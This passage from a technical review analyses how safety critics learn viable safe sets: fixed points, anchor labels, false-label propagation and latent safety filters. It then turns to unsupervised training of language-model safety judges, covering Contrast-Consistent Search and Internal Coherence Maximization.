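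The second theorem keeps the assumptions of the first, adds that moves are deterministic, and gives conditions under which the learned sets are correct. Let C be a set of non-failure states such that, from any state in C, the policy that collected the data stays in C with probability at least α at each move. Suppose that at every layer, and on every state still in the learned set, the network overestimates the share of safe actions by less than the retention threshold and underestimates it by at most α minus the threshold. Then the learned set at layer k contains all of C and lies inside the true Kₖ.

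With a threshold of 10% and possible underestimates of 5 percentage points, α must be at least 15%. The guarantee therefore does not cover a state that can be saved only by an emergency manoeuvre found in 3% of the recordings. The bound on network error is hard to verify, because it has to hold everywhere in the set and not only on average.

Training stops when the learned set has almost stopped shrinking. The program tracks the share of held-out states that pass every layer so far. In the car experiment, it stops after five consecutive checks in which this share changed by at most 0.5 percentage points over eight layers. Stopping early is dangerous because the set may still contain states that crash later. The experiment used 5,000 held-out states, so the set could lose three of them at every layer and still meet this condition.

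#### Results

The first experiment used a simulated car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a round obstacle. Wang and Zhang compared each method's safe set with a numerical solution on 60,000 test states. FISOR, one of the other methods, uses discounted updates to learn from the same 200,000 recorded moves. El-Hajj and colleagues' method uses the car's true equations of motion. The figures are averages over three training runs, and overlap is the number of states in both safe sets divided by the number in at least one.

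| Method | Overlap with the numerical solution | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The difference in overlap between the first two methods is about as large as the variation between runs, so it doesn't establish which is more accurate. Monotone Viability Learning was about 65 times faster and did not need the equations of motion, but it labelled twice as many unsafe states as safe. FISOR never labelled an unsafe state as safe, but it raised false alarms. The exact solution of Fisac's equation would not produce those false alarms, because a path with only positive margins always has a positive value. They probably come from learning with limited data.

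The learned set behaved as expected for iteration from the top. Early layers labelled many doomed states safe, and this error fell sharply with depth while false alarms stayed low. Overlap passed 99% at layer 8, and the three runs stopped at layers 20, 23 and 23.

Wang and Zhang then tested complete control policies on 17 tasks, eight with simulated robots and nine with simulated driving. A policy imitates successful recorded runs, and the critic checks each action before the system takes it. If an action fails the check, the system chooses from ten candidate actions the one with the lowest predicted cost. The cost is a count of safety violations, normalised so that 1 is the permitted limit.

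Their method stayed below the limit on all 17 tasks, with an average cost of 0.04 and reward of 0.56 for robots, and 0.03 and 0.58 for driving. GSCO, a competing method, also met the limit on every task, with an average cost of 0.07 and reward of 0.52 for robots, and 0.15 and 0.42 for driving. Another, LSPC, earned a higher reward of 0.71 in driving but exceeded the limit on average. CPQ met the limit on every driving task but earned a negative reward on each, so a low cost alone doesn't show that a system has learned to tell safe from unsafe actions.

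Removing witness protection raised the cost on the robot tasks and lowered the reward. The cost probably rose because the fallback takes over each time an action is rejected, and the fallback's choice doesn't have to pass the safety check. Wrongly excluding safe states can therefore raise the cost, even though it should make a critic more cautious. A stricter retention threshold had a similar effect on one drone task, where raising it from 0.5% to 20% cut the cost but raising it to 30% increased the cost again.

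### Does gradient descent follow the same path?

The guarantees about iteration may fail for stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches of examples to adjust parameters that many states share. For example, a critic with two parameters might score p as a + b and d as b. It starts with a = 0 and b = 1, so both states count as safe. The critic can represent the correct answer, with a = 1 and b = 0. However, p has no error, so only the error at d changes the parameters. The target for d is 0, which lowers b to 0 and leaves a unchanged. Both states now score 0, so the correction meant for d has also made the critic judge the parked car, p, to be unsafe. Further training can't restore p's score because the loss is already zero.

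Freezing the labels solves this example. If the program records targets of 1 for p and 0 for d, then trains until the critic matches both, it reaches a = 1 and b = 0. Because p's target stays at 1, p has an error as soon as its score starts to fall. Monotone Viability Learning freezes the labels at every layer and makes the set shrink by removing states from a list outside the network. Gradient descent then only has to fit fixed labels accurately.

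Discounted risk also solves it, but slowly. Suppose the same formulas give risks that start at 0. Training raises the risk at d to 0.99, and the risk at p rises with it. The target for p is now 0.99 times its own risk, so its error is only 1% of that risk. The risk at p therefore falls back to 0 at roughly a hundredth of the speed at which the risk at d rose, and this speed approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

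Small or irregular steps are therefore not the main difficulty. The results of Baldan and colleagues cover shrinking learning rates and programs that update one state at a time. But they assume each state has its own table entry, which rules out the interference between p and d. For networks, the usual substitute is a bound on how far errors can grow. Lee and colleagues cite a standard bound for updates that shrink distances by a factor β. If every update is accurate to within e and the policy always picks the action the critic rates highest, the policy's eventual error is at most 2βe/(1 − β)². For β = 0.5 this is 4e, but for β = 0.99 it is 19,800e, which is too large to be useful.

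On this evidence, the objection is enough to reject any general claim that an optimistic start leads a neural critic to the largest safe set. It is weaker against methods that freeze their labels and fit them well. The car experiment supports such a method in a system with three state variables, where a numerical solution was available for comparison. The tests on the 17 larger tasks measured rewards and costs, which can't show which fixed point the critic reached.

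### When the rule changes during training

So far, the recursive rule has stayed fixed while the critic learned. If a policy learns at the same time, the critic has to evaluate a policy that keeps changing. In Rao and colleagues' method, a joint value combines task reward with safety, and the policy picks the action with the highest joint value. The critic estimates the safety of that policy, and its estimate in turn caps the joint value.

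The critic's update is a contraction when the policy is fixed, and the joint value's update is a contraction when the critic is fixed. The combined update may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in value can switch the policy to another action. Suppose the joint value at q slightly favours moving to p. If a small change makes it favour d instead, q goes from safe to doomed under the policy, and the critic's output at q must jump too.

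Rao and colleagues handle this by making the critic learn much faster than the joint value, so the critic has nearly settled before the policy changes much. They prove that, for finite tables of values, learning converges to a set of solutions rather than a single one. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but in their experiments the networks trained stably and had almost no safety violations in testing.

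Coupled learning is easier to analyse if each part can change in only one direction. Yang and colleagues alternate between computing the largest safe set under an uncertain model of the world and using data from inside that set to rule out possible outcomes. A better model can only enlarge the safe set, and a larger set can only improve the model, so in a finite system the process reaches a point where neither changes. The result still depends on the starting point, because the system may collect data only inside the current safe set. If the first safe set is empty, the system can't collect any data, and the process stops in the first round with everything still judged unsafe.

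## How anchor data changes the choice

Anchor data are labels that an engineer gives the critic for states whose safety is already known. For example, a car parked on level ground is safe, and a car sliding towards a wall is not. Training either holds these labels fixed or gives them a weight in the loss, while the recursion fills in the remaining states. The position of the labels matters more than their number, because one label can determine the critic's answers across a whole region of states, while even a million labels elsewhere may not rule out any solution.

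### Which labels remove a solution

In the six-state example, the vehicle at p is parked, q can move to p or d, r1 and r2 lead to each other, and d leads only to the crash at c. A label removes every consistent safe set that disagrees with it:

| Labels | Consistent safe sets that remain |
|---|---|
| none | empty, {p, q}, {r1, r2}, {p, q, r1, r2} |
| c unsafe, d unsafe, or both | all four |
| p safe | {p, q}, {p, q, r1, r2} |
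| p safe, r1 unsafe | {p, q} |
| p safe, r1 safe | {p, q, r1, r2} |
| d safe | none |

Failure examples are often the easiest labels to collect, because every crash leaves a record. They don't rule out any of the four solutions here, since all four already exclude c and d. In any system whose moves are all known, every consistent safe set lies inside the largest one and so excludes every doomed state, which means that correct "unsafe" labels never remove a solution. A single "safe" label rules out "everything is unsafe", but no number of "unsafe" labels can, because that solution agrees with all of them.

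The labels "p safe" and "r1 unsafe" leave only one solution, which is wrong because a vehicle at r1 never crashes. When all the moves are known, a correct "unsafe" label never narrows the choice of solution.

Failure examples do help when the data lack some moves. Without the step from d to c, the example has eight consistent safe sets. Labelling d unsafe removes the four that include d, so the label substitutes for the missing move.

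More generally, a label adds information only at a state where the remaining solutions disagree. Once p is labeled "safe", labeling q adds no information, because every solution gives p and q the same verdict.

We can also work out how many "safe" labels a finite system needs. Two loops belong to the same group if a vehicle can travel from each to the other without failing. A group is *final* if a vehicle in it can't reach any other group without failing. The labels leave the largest safe set as the only solution exactly when, for every final group, there is a "safe" label at a state from which a vehicle can reach that group and no other without failing.

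These labels are enough. If a labelled state can reach only one group, it can be safe only if that group is safe, and then every state that can reach the group is safe too. Every state that can avoid failure can reach some final group, so the labels cover all of these states. If a final group has no such label, the states that can reach some other group form a consistent safe set that agrees with every correct "safe" label but leaves out the unlabelled group.

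The six-state example needs two labels. Ten loops that cannot reach one another need ten. If the ten loops are in a line and each can reach the next, one label on the last loop is enough. A label on the first loop would remove only the empty set and leave ten solutions.

### Labels upstream of a choice

Suppose we add a junction j, from which a vehicle can move to p or r1. The four solutions become the empty set, {j, p, q}, {j, r1, r2} and {j, p, q, r1, r2}. Labelling j safe removes only the empty set. The parked car, the loop or both must then be safe, but the label doesn't determine which.

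This matters when labels come from logs. A log might show only that a vehicle left j and was undamaged an hour later, which supports a label for j. If it also shows that the vehicle parked at p, the engineer can label p, which is more informative. But a recording that ends after an hour without a crash doesn't prove that a state is safe forever, which is why the witness protection in Monotone Viability Learning expires.

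A false "unsafe" label at the junction does much more damage. If j is unsafe, consistency requires p and r1 to be unsafe too, because a move to a safe state would make j safe. This one wrong label therefore leaves only the trivial solution, the empty set.

### A floor and a ceiling

Let A be a self-supporting set of states labelled "safe". Any consistent safe set that contains A must also contain every state that can reach A without failing. Together, A and those states are consistent, so they form a *floor*, the smallest solution that agrees with the "safe" labels. For example, labelling p "safe" gives the floor {p, q}.

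Labels that don't support themselves may have no floor. For example, if j is the only label, {j, p, q} and {j, r1, r2} both agree with it, and neither contains the other.

The "unsafe" labels determine the *ceiling*, which is the largest solution that agrees with them. If a state is unsafe, so is every state that a vehicle can reach from it without failing. The ceiling therefore consists of the states that can reach some failure-free loop that no state labelled "unsafe" can reach. With no "unsafe" labels, the ceiling is the largest safe set. Labelling r1 unsafe lowers it to {p, q}.

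Every remaining solution lies between the floor and the ceiling. The labels and the recursion determine the verdict wherever the floor and ceiling agree. At states where they differ, such as r1 and r2 when only p has a label, the result depends on the update rule, the starting scores and discounting. If the floor contains a state with an "unsafe" label, the labels contradict each other and no solution remains.

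Control engineers compute both bounds. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (Liu and Ozay, 2022) describes an "inside-out" algorithm that starts from a known invariant set and repeatedly adds the states from which a controller can enter it. An "outside-in" algorithm starts from all permitted states and removes some in each round. Engineers can stop the inside-out algorithm at any round and use the result, because every intermediate set is invariant. If they stop the outside-in algorithm early, the set may still contain doomed states.

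The floor can stay far below the largest safe set even in a very simple system. In one of Liu and Ozay's examples, the state is a single number x. With values chosen to fit their formulas, the next state is 0.5x + u + w, where the controller picks u between −1 and 1 and a disturbance then adds any w between −2 and 2. The controller must keep x between −10 and 10, which it can always do. But if the known safe set is the interval from −2 to 2, the inside-out algorithm never adds anything to it. From x = 3, for instance, the controller can bring the next state down to 0.5, but the disturbance can push it up to 2.5, outside the known set. If the known interval is slightly wider, from −2.1 to 2.1, the algorithm reaches the full interval from −10 to 10 after seven rounds.

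Liu and Ozay prove that this is typical of linear systems with convex, bounded limits. If a convex known set eventually grows in every direction, it keeps growing towards the largest invariant set, and the remaining distance shrinks exponentially. Their proof blends the known set with the largest one, which makes sense for positions on a line but has no equivalent for a parking space and a separate loop of road.

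In some systems, a single anchor point is enough. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) describes a method that starts from the equilibrium, where the system can rest, and in each round adds the states from which a controller can force the system there in one more move. According to Liu and Ozay, a linear system without disturbances meets their growth condition if the controls can steer it in every direction and the equilibrium lies strictly inside the limits. This makes the equilibrium a natural place for anchor data.

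### Facts and constraints

There are two ways to use a label. As a *constraint*, it leaves Φ unchanged and rejects the fixed points that disagree with it, as in the counts above. As a *fact*, it changes the recursion. The program adds the labelled state to the safe set, or removes it, in every round, whatever Φ says about it. The two uses can give different answers:

| Label | Solutions if it is a constraint | Solutions if it is a fact |
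|---|---|---|
| p safe | {p, q}, {p, q, r1, r2} | the same two |
| d safe | none | {q, d}, {p, q, d}, {q, d, r1, r2}, {p, q, d, r1, r2} |
| q unsafe | empty, {r1, r2} | empty, {p}, {r1, r2}, {p, r1, r2} |

The labels "d safe" and "q unsafe" are both false, and their effects depend on whether training treats them as constraints or as facts. If "d safe" is a constraint, it leads to a contradiction, because the only move from d leads to the crash. If it is a fact, it overrides that move and leaves four solutions, all of them wrong. If "q unsafe" is a constraint, the parked car's state, p, must also be unsafe, because q can move to p. If it is a fact, it works like adding q to the failure set, and p can still be safe.

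For "safe" labels, the two uses give the same result whenever the labelled states support themselves. In that case, Φ keeps all the labelled states in any safe set that contains them, so adding them again changes nothing.

The same distinction exists in logic programming. Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, compare adding a statement as a fact with adding a constraint that rejects any answer without it. With the fact, a reasoner must believe the statement, whereas with the constraint, it must find support for the statement in the other rules. If there are no other rules, the program with the fact has one answer and the program with the constraint has none.

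On their own, the rules that derive "safe" have only the empty stable model. Adding safe(p) as a fact gives the stable model in which p and q are safe, which is the floor. Adding it as a constraint instead leaves no stable model, because safe(p) is supported only by itself. Anchor facts therefore make it practical to require a derivation of safety, although any loop that cannot reach an anchor still counts as unsafe.

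A training program can replace the recursive target at a labelled state with the label, which treats the label as a fact, or keep both targets, which is closer to treating the label as a constraint. If state d has a recursive target of 0 and a label of 1, no score fits both, so the loss at d stays above zero when both targets are kept. Engineers can look for such leftover errors to find labels that contradict the recorded moves, whereas replacing the target would hide the contradiction.

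### Weighted anchors

Engineers who don't fully trust their labels can give each one a weight. *Reactive Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes the equivalent in logic programming, where a *weak constraint* adds a penalty to each answer that violates it and the solver returns the answers with the lowest total penalty. Suppose r1 is labeled safe with weight 0.3 and r2 is labeled unsafe with weight 0.1. Every consistent solution gives both states the same verdict, so it violates one of the labels. The penalty is 0.1 if the loop is judged safe and 0.3 if it is judged unsafe, so the solver returns safe.

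A critic trained by gradient descent can also trade consistency against the labels. Let v1 and v2 be its scores for r1 and r2, with 1 meaning safe, and let training minimise

(v1 − v2)² + λ1(v1 − 1)² + λ2 v2²

The first term measures disagreement around the loop, and the other two measure disagreement with the labels. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

v2 = λ1 / (λ1 + λ2 + λ1λ2) and v1 = (1 + λ2) v2

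With λ1 = 0.3 and λ2 = 0.1, the scores are about 0.77 at r1 and 0.70 at r2. Both exceed the threshold of 0.5, so both states in the loop count as safe, matching the label with the larger weight. Swapping the weights gives scores of about 0.30 and 0.23, and both states count as unsafe. A program that treats its targets as constants converges to the same scores, since it pulls each state towards the other's score and towards its own label.

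Large weights give the states in the loop very different scores. If both weights are 10, the scores are about 0.92 and 0.08. The critic then matches both labels, but it classifies r1 as safe even though the only move from r1 leads to a state it classifies as unsafe.

If r1 has the only label, both scores reach 1 for any positive anchor weight, and the weight affects only how long this takes. When each update uses a step size of 0.1 and constant targets, halving the remaining error takes about 50 updates with a weight of 0.3 and about 1,400 with a weight of 0.01. An anchor with a small weight can therefore seem to have failed when training stopped too soon.

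Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, compared weighted and exact anchors in neural networks. They started from DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy an equation linking the safety value at each moment to its value slightly later. At the end of the time period, the correct value is simply the safety margin, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle. DeepReach includes this boundary condition as a weighted term in the loss. Their own method, ExactBC, builds it into the formula for the value:

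value = margin + (time remaining) × (network output)

When no time remains, the second term is zero, so the value equals the margin whatever the network outputs. They also tested a version without the time factor, which gives the network the margin as a starting point but does not force the boundary to be exact. The table shows the share of states that each method could certify at a 99.99% safety level, averaged over five training runs.

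| Task | DeepReach | Margin as a head start | ExactBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel | 44.1% | 41.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot | 41.4% | 35.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing | 0.4% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Several aircraft | 62.3% | 55.1% | 68.6% |

The head start alone did worse than DeepReach on three of the four tasks, so the improvement seems to come from making the boundary exact. DeepReach did poorly even though Singh and colleagues used a scheme that adjusts the weight during training. The certification step corrects each value for the network's estimated error, so a very inaccurate network ends up with almost no certified states. The 0.4% therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network classified nearly every state as unsafe.

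This technique needs a known value for every state at the final time. When a problem has no final time, engineers usually have labels for only a few states and can force the output only at those states.

### How a false label spreads

Suppose every state in the six-state example starts out labeled unsafe, and someone adds "d safe" as a fact. In the next round, q becomes safe because it can move to d. Nothing else changes, so the critic settles on {q, d} as the safe set. The critic labels q correctly, but a filter that uses it would block the safe move to p and allow the fatal move to d.

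If a false "safe" label is treated as a fact, every state with a route to the labelled state also counts as safe. For example, if d were falsely labelled safe, all 50 states in a corridor leading only to d would count as safe. A false "unsafe" label usually spreads less far, because a state becomes unsafe only when all its moves lead to unsafe states. Labelling p unsafe also makes q unsafe, since the only other move from q leads to d, but the junction j can stay safe because it also has a move to r1.

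When labels are weighted, the damage from a false label depends on the training rule. For example, suppose a corridor ends in a crash state whose score is fixed at 0, and the state N moves before the crash has a false "safe" label with weight λ. If the program treats targets as constants, the labeled state's score settles at λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.23 for a weight of 0.3, wherever the label is. If the gradient also passes through the targets, the label raises the scores of later states too, and the labeled state's score becomes λN/(1 + λN). At the same weight, that score is 0.23 if the label is one move before the crash and 0.75 if it is ten moves before. In the ten-move case, every state seven to ten moves from the crash scores above 0.5, and so does any state that leads only into that part of the corridor.

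An engineer can check "safe" labels before training by applying Φ once to the set of labelled states. If the result contains every state in the set and the recorded moves are correct, coinduction proves that all the labels are true. The set {p} passes this check, and {d} fails. A correct label can also fail if the set is missing other states it depends on, as r1 does without r2. The engineer then needs to add more states.

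The check is less reliable when a learned model supplies the moves. In a *latent safety filter*, a neural network called a world model predicts what follows each action, and the critic learns from these predictions. The failure labels may be learned too. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes latent safety filters whose safety margin comes from a classifier trained on labelled observations.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can produce false evidence of safety. Their simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the training data contained no examples of it entering one of them. When the world model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. This predicted escape has the same effect as a false "safe" label, because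 it makes every state that leads into the region look safer than it is.

To fix this, Seo and colleagues add failure examples automatically. Several networks predict the result of each action, and if they disagree by more than a threshold, the method counts the result as a failure. These failures serve as "unsafe" facts, which lower the ceiling around unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues choose the threshold using held-out recordings, so that disagreement about familiar actions rarely exceeds it.

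They tested this on a car, using 1,000 recorded safe runs and no failures. The critic recognised 93% of the truly safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 changed these figures to 98% and 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 changed them to 85% and 96%.

In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter that used only known failures, and 20% with one that also treated uncertain predictions as failures. With the extra failure labels, the filter overrode 38% of actions instead of 7%, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. The success rate still rose from 68% to 72%.

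Two other methods made the critic more pessimistic during training without identifying new failures. With these methods, the arm failed in 33% and 41% of runs. In this experiment, general pessimism was not a substitute for labels in the right places.

### A binary critic with safe anchors

Castellano and colleagues built their safety critic around anchor data. They assume deterministic moves, a finite number of actions and a continuous, bounded set of states. If w(s, a) is 1 when action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise, their binary Bellman equation becomes

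w(s, a) = (1 − i(s)) · max over a′ of w(s′, a′)

where i(s) is 1 only at failure states and s′ is the next state. Let C be the set of states with at least one safe action. Unless a solution labels every action unsafe, its C is a region that some policy can stay in forever and that no outside state can enter. Their main theorem also states that any policy that avoids the actions labelled unsafe keeps the system in C.

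The equation implies that if an action is safe, the current state is not a failure and the next state also has a safe action. The system can therefore stay in C indefinitely by taking only safe actions. Suppose a non-failure state outside C had an action leading into C. That action would be safe under the equation, so the state would be in C, which is a contradiction. The proof excludes moves from failure states because episodes end there.

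The theorem covers functions that satisfy the equation at every state and action. The trained network only has to agree with it on a stored sample of moves. Training works as follows:

1. Fit the network to a set of state-action pairs already known to be safe.
2. Run ten episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network labels safe, and store the moves.
3. Compute a target for each stored move from the network's own outputs. Keep the moves whose targets are unsafe and discard the others.
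4. Retrain and recompute the targets until the network gives the correct label for every anchor and every move kept, then collect more episodes.

Castellano and colleagues report observing that the anchors help prevent collapse into "everything is unsafe". They do not compare training with and without anchors, so the paper doesn't measure the effect. There is still reason to expect it, because the third step discards every move with a safe target, which leaves the anchors as the only "safe" examples in the training set. A network that labels everything unsafe would fit the data perfectly without the anchors, but it fails the check in step 4 when they are included.

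Discarding those moves also weakens the consistency check. It ensures that any action the network labels safe has a safe target, but it doesn't check the targets of actions labeled unsafe. On complete data, the accepted safe sets therefore only have to be self-supporting. This excludes every doomed state but allows extra false alarms. In the six-state example with p as the anchor, the check accepts {p} and {p, r1, r2} as well as the two fixed points that contain p. The critic can label q unsafe without penalty because the move from q to p has a safe target and so is not in the training set.

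False alarms can also persist because the program never tries actions that the network currently labels unsafe. The starting point reduces this problem, because a network trained only on safe examples is unlikely to label anything unsafe at first. Training therefore resembles iteration from the top, with the anchors held fixed.

#### The pendulum experiment

The paper tests the method on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. A motor at the pivot can apply five levels of torque. The anchors are a small grid of state-action pairs near the upright position, which is an unstable equilibrium. Each episode starts from a safe state and ends at a failure or after 200 moves. The baseline is the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues, with γ = 0.9999. The training comparison covers five random seeds.

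The binary critic had far fewer failures during training. Afterwards, its policy chose at random among the actions labelled safe and kept the pendulum from falling in all or almost all episodes (the result is "perfect" in the paper's text and "almost perfect" in a caption). The discounted critic matched this only at its strictest thresholds, which left it fewer actions to choose from. In plots comparing the learned safe region with a numerical solution, the learned region lay inside the true one.

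These results show that the method can work without discounting, but the pendulum is an easy test for anchors. If the motor can return the pendulum to the upright position from every safe state, a self-supporting set of anchors at that position has a floor equal to the largest safe set, so the labels allow only one consistent solution. A system with two separate safe regions would be harder, because anchors in one region would not determine the safety judgments in the other.

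The critic in *FAITH* (2026), which trains safety filters for systems with many state variables, uses discounting instead of anchors and needs no known safe region. According to the paper, the critic's solution can differ from the true safety value, and its output is a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate.

To measure what anchors contribute, researchers could train the same critic on a system with two safe regions, using anchors in neither, one or both. They would need to count unsafe states labeled safe separately from safe states labeled unsafe (false alarms), as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) does when it compares learned safe sets with a known answer. If training without anchors ends in collapse, the critic never labels an unsafe state as safe, so only the false-alarm rate would reveal the problem.

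## Language-model judges trained without labels

A language model can act as a safety judge by answering whether a request, a piece of code or a list of commands is safe. Researchers have tried to train such judges without outside labels by requiring their answers to agree with one another. Unlike the recursion in Φ, this requirement involves no moves from one question to the next, and its rules need not be monotone, so the lattice results only partly apply.

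One common rule is that a statement and its negation must get opposite verdicts. Calling one true makes the other false, as with the two judges who each approve unless the other does. Given n questions, each with a "yes" and a "no" statement, a judge that follows the rule marks exactly n of the 2n statements true. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of true statements, and none contains another because they are all the same size, so there is no largest solution. The rule that two phrasings of a question must get the same verdict is monotone and has a largest solution, but that solution calls everything safe.

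As with Φ, something other than the loss has to choose among the consistent answers.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, instead of in the output itself. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activation for each "Yes" text and does the same for "No". It then trains a *probe*, a linear classifier, to convert each activation into a probability that the text is true.

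If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, which a probe can achieve by outputting 0.5 for every text. The second term measures confidence and penalizes that solution, adding 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The confidence term is also insufficient by itself, because it is zero when the probe assigns both texts a probability of 0.

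Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy with each group taken as the true one and reported the higher result, which requires labels. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the statement "both are true" is also false, and the group it falls into is the false one. This works because swapping true and false changes the truth table for "and" but not the one for negation.

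On ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after calibration, and a probe trained on the true labels gave 83.7%. Starting the prompt with a series of absurd answers lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

### Arbitrary features satisfy the same loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet CCS's consistency condition, although the case for CCS was that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all others. The paper also proved that reversing any probe's verdicts on any chosen questions leaves a symmetric version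 of the loss unchanged.

A linear probe can't express every property, so in practice the candidate solutions are features that the model represents linearly. To see which of these CCS would find, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance (50%). Many probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Others did not, although the runs differed only in the probe's random starting values, so the starting point determined the solution, much as it did for the scores of r1 and r2.

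Their other tests used more natural distractions. When each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In another test, the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except on questions about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes then matched her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs as such. In the first of these tests, the probes could have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

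Additional logical rules would probably exclude a solution that tracks the word "banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude one that tracks Alice's opinion. A person's beliefs also mostly obey the rules for "not" and "and", and a language model is likely to represent the beliefs of many people because it learns to predict what they write.

Consistency may have contributed little to the original results. Burns and colleagues also tried sorting statements along the direction in which the paired activations differed most. This method uses no consistency loss, yet its accuracy averaged 70.1%, almost as high as that of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Both seem to find the most *salient* feature, the one that most strongly shapes the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of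 Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference, the wording of the answer, but the next most salient one may not be knowledge.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's own predictions to choose the labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labelled examples D with a high score:

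U(D) = α · Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − (number of inconsistent pairs)

The sum, called *mutual predictability*, is high when a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text, can guess each label from the others. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to speed up the search.

Mutual predictability has a trivial solution, which is to give every example the same label. If a hundred examples are all labeled "True", the model will predict "True" for the next one whatever it contains. The second part of the score is meant to prevent this. In a comparison task, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, and ICM gives them opposite labels, so the labels cannot all be the same. In mathematics, the rule is that two different answers to a problem cannot both be correct. As worded, this rule prevents ICM from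 labeling every solution correct but still allows it to label every solution wrong.

An example from the paper uses two pairs of opposite claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code and the reverse. Of the 16 ways to label these four claims true or false, four are consistent. Two of them don't express a single concept, because honesty is paired with cheating in one and lying with correct code in the other. In the third, honesty and correct code are labelled more harmless. In the fourth, lying and cheating are, and this labelling is just as systematic because it reverses every label in the third. The only reason to reject it is the meaning of "harmless", which the model has learned from human text. ICM can therefore settle the true/false ambiguity that CCS leaves open, but it does so with information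 that originally came from people.

#### How the search works

The number of possible labellings doubles with every example, so ICM builds up the set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the others.
3. Repair any inconsistent pairs by trying the permitted combinations and choosing the one with the highest score.
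4. Keep the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and decreases.

Early on, accepting some worse results helps the search escape poor solutions. At T = 10, it accepts a result that lowers U by 5 about 61% of the time, compared with less than 1% at T = 1.

The number of starting labels affects the outcome. With none, the model has too little context to understand the task and performs close to chance. Labelling every example at random often trapped the search in a poor solution, and so did starting from the model's unaided predictions. Eight labels are enough for the model to tell what kind of task it has, even if half are wrong, and they leave little noise to correct. The search can overwrite these labels, so they are not anchor data. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one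 benchmark fell only moderately.

#### Results and a task it cannot learn

The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with CCS probes and with models trained on outside labels. The GSM8K task is to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to judge which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The outside labels are the benchmark's correct answers for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and one crowdworker's choices for Alpaca.

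| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Without the consistency rule, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label everywhere. On TruthfulQA this happened rarely.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail, using pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. "Prefer the poem about the sun" satisfies the consistency rule as well as any other preference does, but nothing led the model to connect the sun with quality. ICM depends on salience, as CCS did when it found bananas, so it misses a rule that people want if the rule is arbitrary enough.

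Finally, they used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and these labels trained a *reward model*, which scores replies during further training. When another Anthropic reward model scored the resulting assistant, it matched one trained with human labels on average. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. In a direct test of the two reward models, the one trained on the same number of human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. The difference was largest on two difficult sets, where most of the reward models were close to chance and the human-supervised one reached 66%.

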